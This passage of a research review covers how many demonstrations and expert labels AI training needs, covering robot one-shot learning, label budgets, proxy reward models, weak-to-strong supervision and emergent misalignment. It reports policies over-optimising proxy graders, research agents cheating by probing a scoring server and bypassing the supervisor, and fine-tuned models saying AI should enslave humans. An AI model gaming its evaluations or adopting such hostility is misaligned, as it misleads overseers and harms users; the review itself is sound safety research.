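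In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that attempts a task after receiving a single demonstration in its input, with no change to its weights. Its average success rate over ten tasks was 59%. Ten training steps on about 50 demonstrations per task, or five minutes of data, raised the average to 83%. Generalist says it did not explicitly train the model to learn from demonstrations in its input. The tasks were short and simple, such as twisting the lid off a jar, and IoT Tech News (2026) calls the success rates modest.

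Some of that 59% may not have depended on the demonstration, since a model might twist the lid off a jar simply because that is what people usually do with jars. Zhou and colleagues checked for this in their policies by showing them a video of the wrong task. On tasks from its training, ACT's success fell from 81% to about 30%, so some of its success did not depend on the video. Another policy's success fell from 67% to 3% or less. The same check would make one-demonstration results much easier to interpret.

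Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, reports that its model π0.7 attempted jobs with kitchen appliances for which the company had collected no demonstrations. A person coached the model with step-by-step instructions, so the attempts still took human time. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the model did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports a stronger result, 80% success at folding T-shirts on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. This is evidence that a skill can move from one robot to another, which is different from learning a skill that nobody has demonstrated.

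Physical Intelligence still expects customers to supply data. According to its list of announcements, a beta service announced in October 2026 lets customers upload recordings and fine-tune the company's models for their own robots.

### Which measures of capability predict fewer demonstrations

Pretraining that resembles the new job is the best predictor of how few demonstrations a robot will need. The Toyota team's controlled comparison supports this most strongly, and the average gains from 15 to 45 tasks in *The Imitator Game* also support it. The results with dexterous hands show why the resemblance matters, since π0.5 had plenty of robot pretraining but on the wrong kind of body. The total amount of pretraining is a less reliable predictor on its own. N1.6 and N1.7 had more than N1.5 but usually needed more demonstrations.

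Zero-shot success on a new task is a poor predictor of success after a few demonstrations. The GR00T models show this within one family, and Zhou and colleagues' published figures allow a broader check. Across their fifteen variants in simulation, the correlation between average zero-shot success on new tasks and average success after pretraining and ten demonstrations is about −0.3, weak enough to be chance. No variant exceeded 13% zero-shot success, so the scores could differ only slightly. Success on tasks from pretraining was a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.8, though many of the variants share components and are hardly independent. Starting accuracy was also a weak predictor on language tasks.

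None of these experiments trains several sizes of model on the same data to test the effect of size, as researchers have done with language models. The newer GR00T models have larger action heads than N1.5 and did worse with few demonstrations, but they differ in other ways too, so this result is not evidence that larger robot models need more demonstrations.

If relevant pretraining is what reduces the number of demonstrations needed, someone still has to collect the pretraining data. Suppose a new task would take 10 hours of demonstrations from scratch, and pretraining like Toyota's saves 85% of them. That saves 8.5 hours per task, so it takes 200 tasks to make up for 1,700 hours of pretraining recordings. A robot company with many customers can reach 200 tasks, but a laboratory with three tasks would need someone else to share a pretrained model. Video of people at work could reduce the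 amount of robot recording needed, but only for jobs that people already do in front of a camera.

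## Experiments with scarce but reliable expert judgement

Judging a specialist's work can take far longer than recording a simple robot demonstration. If the budget argument is right, then as models improve, a developer with a fixed amount of expert time should collect fewer judgements and have experts take more care over each. To test this, researchers have to hold the budget constant while varying the number of judgements and the care taken over each, as Mallen and Belrose did with pretrained language models in 2024.

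### Good labels at $1, weak labels at $0.10

The experiments used tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. A good label was the correct answer from the dataset, with an imaginary price of $1. The experiments are meant to represent problems where a real label costs far more. A weak label cost $0.10 and came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, which had trained on 8,000 correct answers and still made many mistakes. A stronger model, Llama-3-8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

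The best way to spend the money depended on how much there was:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. Sixty-four good labels are too few to train on, while 640 weak ones at least push the model in the right direction. Mallen and Belrose call this the *quantity-dominant* regime.
- From $256 to just under $1,024, it was best to buy many weak labels and some good ones. This is the *mixed* regime.
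- From $1,024 upwards, it was best to buy only good labels, because there was enough money for the model to learn nearly all it could from them. This is the *quality-dominant* regime.

The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three of the tasks.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
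| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money spent on each kind. With $1,025, weak labels still made up 30% of the labels in the best mix, but only about 4% of the cost.

Diminishing returns explain the mixed regime. If $a$ is accuracy, and $n_w$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of weak and good labels, the best purchase that includes both kinds satisfies

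$$\frac{1}{0.10}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial n_w} \;=\; \frac{1}{1}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial n_g}$$

so the last dollar spent on weak labels raises accuracy by as much as the last dollar spent on good ones. The first weak labels teach a lot per dollar. Once the model has learnt most of what they can teach, it makes sense to switch. When the weak labels came from a better model, with 4 billion parameters, they worked better by themselves and mixing mattered less.

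Mallen and Belrose also looked for ways to get more accuracy from the same budget. Putting two worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. It hardly mattered whether the examples had correct labels, so they probably just helped the model recognise the task. Mallen and Belrose also tried buying good labels only for the questions the model was least sure about. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but it made no difference at larger budgets. With this method, the expert also can't start labelling until the first stage of training has finished.

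One step of the budget argument is that an expert who spends ten times as long on a label makes it more accurate. This experiment can't show that, because its good labels were correct by definition.

### Whether a larger model shifts the balance

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with three models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Training on 256 or 1,024 good examples did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3-8B, but it brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3-70B, a larger model from the same family. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. For a given budget, the smaller the model, the more it helped to buy more examples rather than better ones.

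The budget argument predicts this shift. It is also plausible for this task, because a model can't learn 57 subjects from a few hundred exam questions. The examples mostly have to get the model to output what it has already learned, and a larger model has learned more that is correct.

Mallen and Belrose nevertheless call their results "weak evidence" that larger models need fewer examples and that the mixed regime persists at smaller budgets as models grow. The GPT-4o-mini result is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's service may use better training settings, and OpenAI may already have trained the model in ways that make exam questions especially easy. GPT-4o-mini also kept its original output layer, whereas the Llama models had to learn a new one from the same few examples.

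The Llama models make a fairer comparison, but there are only two of them. "Most of what it knows" is also measured against each model's own best score, so the result isn't a data-efficiency multiplier. The larger model's best score is presumably higher, so it probably also needs fewer examples to reach any given score, but the experiment doesn't establish how many fewer.

Greenblatt welcomed the paper as a first attempt and listed what better experiments would need:

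- A series of models that differ in size but not in training. The Llama 3 family had only three that were roughly comparable, and an older, better standardised family called Pythia was too weak. AI developers might have to run this experiment themselves.
- Tasks closer to the real problem, especially predicting which of two attempts at a difficult piece of agentic work people would prefer.
- A wider search for training methods.
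- Eventually, human labellers, in case their mistakes differ from those of a small model.

The tasks matter because yes-or-no questions leave a model little room to produce something that only looks good. The benchmarks also contain too many errors to measure accuracy above 99%, which a developer might require of a model that checks code for security holes. At that level, good labels could matter more, because they settle borderline cases, or less, if the model already has a clear representation of the right answer.

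### Training against a stand-in for the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied longer pieces of work with no single right answer. They assume, as Shlegeris does, that an expert could judge any one of the outputs but not all of them.

The experiments used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, which had to take one researcher about a week. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, played the expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy reward model started as a copy of the model in training.

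A policy that trains for a high proxy score will at first improve by the expert's standards too, because the proxy and the expert agree about a good deal. Later it finds the points on which they disagree. The proxy's score keeps rising while the expert's score falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. With a proxy that had only the expert's grading instructions, this happened within a few hundred training steps, and the exact point varied between runs. Ye and Benton found it hard to undo afterwards, so their method tries to stop in time:

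1. Train the policy against the proxy's scores.
2. Every so often, have the expert score a small sample of the policy's work. If the expert's score has fallen, stop.
3. Ask the expert for written feedback on the policy's latest work.
4. Use the feedback to update the proxy, either by changing its grading instructions or by fine-tuning it.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated proxy.

(Fine-tuned proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton could update them at fixed intervals and skip the check in step 2.)

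A short calculation shows when training against a proxy should work. For each prompt the policy writes several answers. An answer's *advantage*, $A$, is how far its score lies above or below the average for that prompt. Training makes an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, so for a small step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)$$

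Multiplying by the expert's score, $R_{\text{exp}}$, and adding up over all answers gives the change in the expert's average score:

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)\big]$$

This is positive whenever the proxy tends to prefer the same answers to a prompt as the expert does. The agreement can be loose, but it has to last, and the formula only describes answers the policy writes now. In practice, a similar estimate based on the model's training gradients mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling, possibly because the stories could deteriorate very suddenly, for example by becoming incoherent or far too long.

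### How much expert feedback the method saved

To find the best achievable result, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. The average score rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the experiment plans. They measured what share of that rise each method that used less expert judgement achieved. This share is the *performance gap recovered*. A method that raised the stories' average by 19.5 points would have recovered 50%.

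| Proxy | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Experiment plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved, with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on less expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more expert feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

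An expert sample is one output that the expert grades. Even the unimproved proxy required some expert samples, because every 50 to 100 steps the expert had to check whether to stop.

A *rubric* tells the grader what to look for and how many points to give for it. The strong model wrote each rubric after comparing its own grades with the proxy's on ten pieces of work. For the stories, the rubrics helped a lot in the first round and hardly at all afterwards. For the experiment plans, they did slightly worse than no improvement at all (35% against 39%). That difference is less than one point on an 18-point gap, so it may be chance, but the rubrics didn't help. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance.

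Writing the rubrics took very little expert feedback, and most of the expert's work went into testing them. For the stories, Ye and Benton wrote 20 candidate rubrics at a time, used 800 expert grades to find the best three, and collected 100 more at each check for over-optimisation. The full run used about 3,000 expert samples. In Cowling's robot experiments, too, testing a policy could take nearly as long as recording more demonstrations. Counting only the examples needed for teaching can therefore greatly underestimate the human work required.

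Fine-tuning the proxy needed more feedback but worked much better. The first batch had to be large, because training on a small number of expert critiques made the Qwen proxy agree with the expert less than before. Agreement improved only with more critiques and several passes through the data. The lightest version for the stories started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. In this one case, teaching a model an expert's judgement took more examples than the thousand or so that were enough to change a model's style in *LIMA*.

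The updates were also necessary. Ye and Benton used fine-tuned proxies from different rounds to train separate fresh copies of Qwen3-8B. A proxy fine-tuned only on the original model's stories could not recover the whole gap, but proxies from the second and third rounds could. All of them matched the expert's judgements about equally well on the original model's stories, but the later ones continued to match for longer as the writing changed.

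This result supports Greenblatt's answer to the Go researchers, that people can correct a reward model by continuing to judge the policy's latest outputs. For short stories, a few rounds of correction were enough, and nothing suggests that the need for feedback grew exponentially. But a weak story is easy for the expert to recognise, and the experiment doesn't cover tasks with far more ways to go wrong, which were part of the exchange with Gleave.

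Ye and Benton found that choosing stories carefully for expert feedback worked no better than choosing them at random. They tried the stories where the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and those where the proxy and the expert disagreed most, but neither led to better rubrics or example prompts. Christiano had hoped to save human effort by asking people only about the most informative cases, and Mallen and Belrose found a small gain from doing so. Ye and Benton tested only proxies that learnt from their prompts, which could take in five or ten graded stories at once, so the idea might still work for fine-tuning.

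### Why written feedback beat bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's scores without its critiques. This proxy had as much data as the most heavily fine-tuned version, which had recovered the whole gap, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

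A score from 0 to 100 carries at most $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7, bits of information, and usually much less, because Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points. The proxy can't determine from a score of 62 whether the expert disliked the dialogue, the ending or the overused metaphors. It may rely on a feature that happens to correlate with low scores, such as length, and the policy will then learn to exploit that. A critique identifies the faults, so a proxy can learn to detect them and can still do so when the writing changes.

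The comparison doesn't entirely isolate the effect of the critiques, though. The proxy that learnt from critiques wrote out its own assessment before giving a score, while the other gave a score directly, so some of the difference may come from reasoning before scoring. A fairer test would let both proxies reason and give only one of them the expert's critiques.

Another result has more practical value for human experts, because it suggests they could write critiques without giving scores. In one version, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's critique without any score, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce such assessments without seeing the critique. They discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique. This proxy recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as one that had also seen scores. Leaving out scores could make the experts' work easier, since people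 often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 66.

### What changes when the expert is a person

The expert in both tasks was a language model, which probably made its judgements easier to learn. Its standards were partly written down, whereas a human editor may have no written standards. The instructions for grading stories, for example, listed clichés and explicit philosophical musings as dislikes, and the unimproved proxy received the same instructions. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also come from the same developer, so Haiku may already have shared some of the expert's preferences. This would help to explain why it recovered 39% of the gap without any feedback.

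The table doesn't establish that better models need less expert feedback. Haiku 4.5, the more capable model, got further without help and recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the expert samples, while Qwen3-8B needed a third. But the two columns also differ in the task, the expert, and the size of the gap, which was less than half as large for the experiment plans. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and don't present the comparison as a test of capability. Such a test would have both models write the same stories for the same expert.

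Human judgement of research is harder to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. This is close to the work that Haiku 4.5 did and Opus 4.5 graded. Benton took part in both studies.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field read 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

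Of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only just. The others included Opus 4.5, which stood in for a human expert in Ye and Benton's second task. Opus 4.5 therefore showed no clear ability to predict what human experts think of similar work. Haiku 4.5 learnt to satisfy Opus 4.5, which may be quite different from satisfying a researcher.

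Newer models were not reliably better. The tested models were released between about October 2025 and August 2026. The earlier ones performed within the range expected from guessing, and so did the later ones, except Fable 5. Models improved very quickly at coding and mathematics over the same period, so general capability seems to be a poor guide to how well a model can stand in for these researchers.

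Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models changed their estimate of which one the researcher would prefer by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this test.

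A few examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and hurt others. Adding examples to the rubric raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54% and lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The best result, 66%, came from Kimi K3 with both the rubric and examples. Judging by their explanations, the models often seemed to use the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked rather than what made a proposal good. The proxy similarly learnt a shortcut from bare scores.

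Readers of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models used few tokens and couldn't search the web or discuss the proposals with anyone. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but it was the only one of five models to improve in both versions of that test.

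### How reliable the experts were

The budget argument assumes that extra time makes judgements more accurate, and TASTE gives some evidence about this. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other about 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. If each pair of proposals has one right answer, and two judges are each right with probability $p$ and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

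$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

An agreement of 53% then means that each judge is right about 62% of the time. At 77%, the figure is about 87%.

Discussion alone did not produce that improvement. Overall, agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. It rose only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and with about 70 comparisons in each group this could be chance. Requiring a two-point difference between the scores raised agreement further. So Baig and colleagues got reliable labels largely by discarding most of the unreliable ones. That is a legitimate way to use a budget, but in the budget argument each extra hour improves the label it is spent on.

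The recorded discussions suggest why more time has a limited effect. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. More discussion won't necessarily settle either of these last two kinds of disagreement, and some may have no right answer until someone runs the experiment.

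We can roughly estimate how much of these researchers' time Ye and Benton's method would take. Individual reading and discussion took about 90 hours in total, or about an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the test. The lightest fine-tuning began with 3,000 critiques, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. But after discussion, the researchers were strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. If only those are good enough to train on, the first batch would take about 2,700 hours. Each update would add half as many hours as the first batch.

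A large AI developer could afford that for an important task, but it might struggle to find enough experienced researchers with time to do the work. The calculation also assumes that a proxy could learn human judgement from the same number of critiques it needed to learn a model's judgement. TASTE doesn't test this, because Baig and colleagues put examples in the models' prompts but didn't fine-tune any model on them. Their whole dataset has about 540 individual assessments, well short of 3,000.

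### Agreeing with experts and being right

A model that fails to predict researchers' preferences may still have good judgement about research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured the results of the experiments a model chose, instead of its agreement with researchers. Models and human experts designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing time counted as twice as good at choosing experiments. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

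Each task in TasteVal produces a score, so a developer could train a model on similar problems without asking an expert to judge each attempt. Many questions in AI safety have no such score. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Shanshan Zhong and colleagues, falls between these two cases. It compares research proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but were far behind on concrete approaches. However, published work shows what researchers chose to do, and some of the ideas they passed over may have been better.

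The same doubt applies to TASTE. When a model disagreed with the researchers, the model may sometimes have been right. A proxy trained to reproduce the researchers' preferences would then also learn their mistakes.

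## Experiments with wrong or unreliable supervision

A developer can make up for a supervisor's random mistakes by collecting more labels, but this doesn't help when the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, because the new labels will contain it too.

Imagine two judges who compare pairs of answers to tax questions, where one answer is right and the other wrong. Both judges pick the right answer 72% of the time. The first judge's mistakes are random. The second judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions, with random slips. On the remaining fifth, the wrong answer quotes a regulation that doesn't apply, and this judge always prefers answers that quote regulations. Suppose the developer collects several independent judgements of each pair and takes a majority vote. The resulting labels are right this often:

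| Judgements per question | Judge with random mistakes | Judge who likes quoted regulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 81% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 80% |
| 25 | 99% | 80% |

The second judge gets stuck at 80%. Training a model on single labels has a similar effect to voting, because random slips have no pattern and tend to average out. A liking for quoted regulations is a pattern, though, and an easy one to learn. If the developer then trains a policy to please this judge, it may start quoting regulations in every answer, and accuracy could fall well below 80%. (This is the over-optimisation that also occurs with proxy reward models.)

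Giving the judge more time helps only if the judge would notice on a second look that the regulation doesn't apply. Otherwise, the main hope is that the model being trained already knows some tax law.

### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a model's own knowledge can make up for a supervisor's mistakes. On a task that people can't judge, nobody would know whether the model had succeeded. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore chose tasks with known answers and had a small model play the part of the human:

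1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. Have it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This score is the ceiling.

Their measure was the performance gap recovered, with the supervisor's score as the baseline:

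$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student with the same supervisor |
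|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovered more |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close | Recovered less |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

The third task is the one developers rely on when they train chatbots with human feedback, and it had the worst results overall.

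The best improvement on the language questions came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the supervisor's label contradicted it. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with this method, presumably because they had less knowledge to be confident about. For chess, using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, improved results. The chain barely helped on the language questions and didn't help at all with chatbot replies, so these results only weakly support the hope that each generation of models can safely supervise the next.

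### When more labels make the student worse

Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited labels, plain fine-tuning should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, mistakes included, and recover none of the gap. The tax judge shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a student model can answer tax questions correctly and weighs two explanations for its labels: either they are correct apart from random mistakes 28% of the time, or they come from a judge with this exact bias towards quoted regulations. On average, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the second explanation by about 1.4. A student that starts out favouring the first by a million to one would favour the second after about 40 labels, because $1.4^{41} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$, and would then predict the judge's answer instead of the right one.

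The calculation shows that sample efficiency can be a disadvantage when labels are wrong, because an efficient learner needs fewer of them to learn the judge's bias. The calculation is simplified, since real networks don't choose between two neat explanations.

The experiments showed some of this effect. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap. But finding that moment required correct labels, which a developer with a real oversight problem wouldn't have.

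Larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy. Human mistakes may be much easier for a model to predict, because they appear often in the human writing used for pretraining. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their results may be too optimistic. Another reason is that the pretraining text probably contained questions much like the test questions, whereas a future model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out.

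### Nine copies of Claude look for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days (800 hours in total), proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

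Several of their methods used the student itself to decide which labels to trust. One estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, partly from whether it matched the untrained student's prediction, then trained on the corrected probabilities. It recovered 78%. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the student already grouped similar texts, and recovered 75%.

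The researchers then applied two of the best methods to judging solutions to maths and coding problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code, still twice the human result. The second method recovered 75% on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

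A trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, gained half a point on Anthropic's preference data, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the most effective method. The full report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had recovered 78%, so the method that recovered 97% seems not to have been tried on a model this large. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because Sonnet's untrained preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and suggest that a better way of eliciting them might work.

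The 97% also somewhat overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so partly fitted their methods to the test. Some agents cheated more directly. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need the supervisor. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted this cheating, but they disqualified the cases they found.

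A more fundamental problem with using this result as evidence about oversight is that the agents made progress because a server that had the right answers reported how much of the gap each idea had recovered. No such server would exist for work that nobody can judge. The developer would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and trust it to work on tasks without them, and the results on code and on Sonnet 4 show that it may not.

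### Demonstrations from people in a hurry

The tasks so far mostly involve choosing between a few fixed answers. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied tasks where the model writes its own answer, namely school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. Both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable. In most of its experiments, a small model supplied both and a larger model learnt from them.

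After fine-tuning on the bad demonstrations, the larger model did better in every setting than the small model that had written them. But it did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, so it had learnt some of the mistakes.

Developers usually follow this stage with training on comparisons between answers. Ye and colleagues used a standard method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable, DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse. When the comparisons were perfectly reliable, DPO helped even if the demonstrations were bad.

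The size of the penalty explains much of the failure. With a small penalty, the model over-optimised for the judge's mistakes. A large penalty prevented this but also kept the model close to its starting point, a model that had just learnt to make errors.

Their remedy uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead of adjusting the model:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
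2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes it memorised.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, put it in the dataset. Replace at most 15% of the demonstrations per round, starting with the choices the judge was most confident about.
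5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the repaired dataset, and repeat.

Each round starts again from the pretrained model, so errors in earlier models can affect the final one only through the data. The method did better than DPO in all four settings with small models as supervisors. Replacing demonstrations without using the judge made performance worse, so even an unreliable judge helped.

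Relabelling works well when the judge's mistakes are random, but poorly when they are consistent. Suppose 500 comparisons are between a right answer and a wrong one, and the new answer is the right one in 300 of them. A judge who is right 70% of the time, with random mistakes, accepts 210 corrections and 60 new errors. Leaving aside the limit on replacements, the dataset gains 150 correct answers. Now suppose the judge still accepts 210 corrections, but the other 200 new answers all contain a kind of mistake that this judge always prefers to the right answer. The judge accepts all 200, and the gain shrinks to 10.

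Ye and colleagues also ran the experiment with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker was asked to explain random forests, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, but described an unmapped area of woodland. Another worker later replaced this description with the model's correct answer. Over two rounds, relabelling steadily improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while the gains from DPO levelled off or came slowly.

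The people in this study were limited more by time than by ability. They could apparently compare answers quite well even in a minute, since the results resembled those with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Writing the demonstrations took roughly 25 hours of work. In that time, they could have written 100 demonstrations at 15 minutes each, which the budget argument supports, but the study didn't test that option.

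### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

A model that learns quickly from good examples may learn just as quickly from bad ones. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports on GPT-4o models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law. The models did much worse at the task even when only 10–25% of the answers were incorrect. At least half of the answers had to be correct for the models to recover consistently strong performance.

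Bad examples can also affect unrelated behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were also harmful or hostile to people, and in some it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

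The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of about 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. That is still high for a model fine-tuned only on code.

In a control experiment, the user in each example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security, and training on the same code did not have this effect. Betley and colleagues therefore think that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. A model could fit the 6,000 examples of code either by learning to write insecure code or by learning to act like someone who would secretly harm a user. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) finds that the second, broader solution fits the training data better and is more robust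 to disturbances. A model can learn the narrow solution, but only with an additional training objective.

This also matters for small, careful datasets. Even when an expert knows exactly which behaviour an example is meant to teach, the model may learn something about the kind of person who would write it.

### Emergent misalignment and model size

Betley and colleagues found that the effect was nearly absent in weaker recent models, while GPT-4.1, which is more capable than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the effect was almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. Its explanation is that inferring a malicious purpose from code examples takes fairly advanced reasoning.

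Schreiber and Goldstein tested this more widely, with GPT-4o and 12 open models of between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became more misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, mostly because of the few models above 200 billion parameters. (GPT-4o is one of these only by an outside estimate of its size.)

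Small models can also show the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in all nine models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using datasets such as bad medical advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Some of that is less surprising, because a model that has learnt to endanger patients will naturally do badly on questions about human safety. The studies suggest that larger models are more susceptible, but that the size at which the effect appears depends on the data.

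The two main studies disagree about whether stopping training early can prevent broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learnt to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs where broad misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learnt about the task. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during training and doubted that early stopping would work, because the model was still getting better at the task as its misalignment grew.

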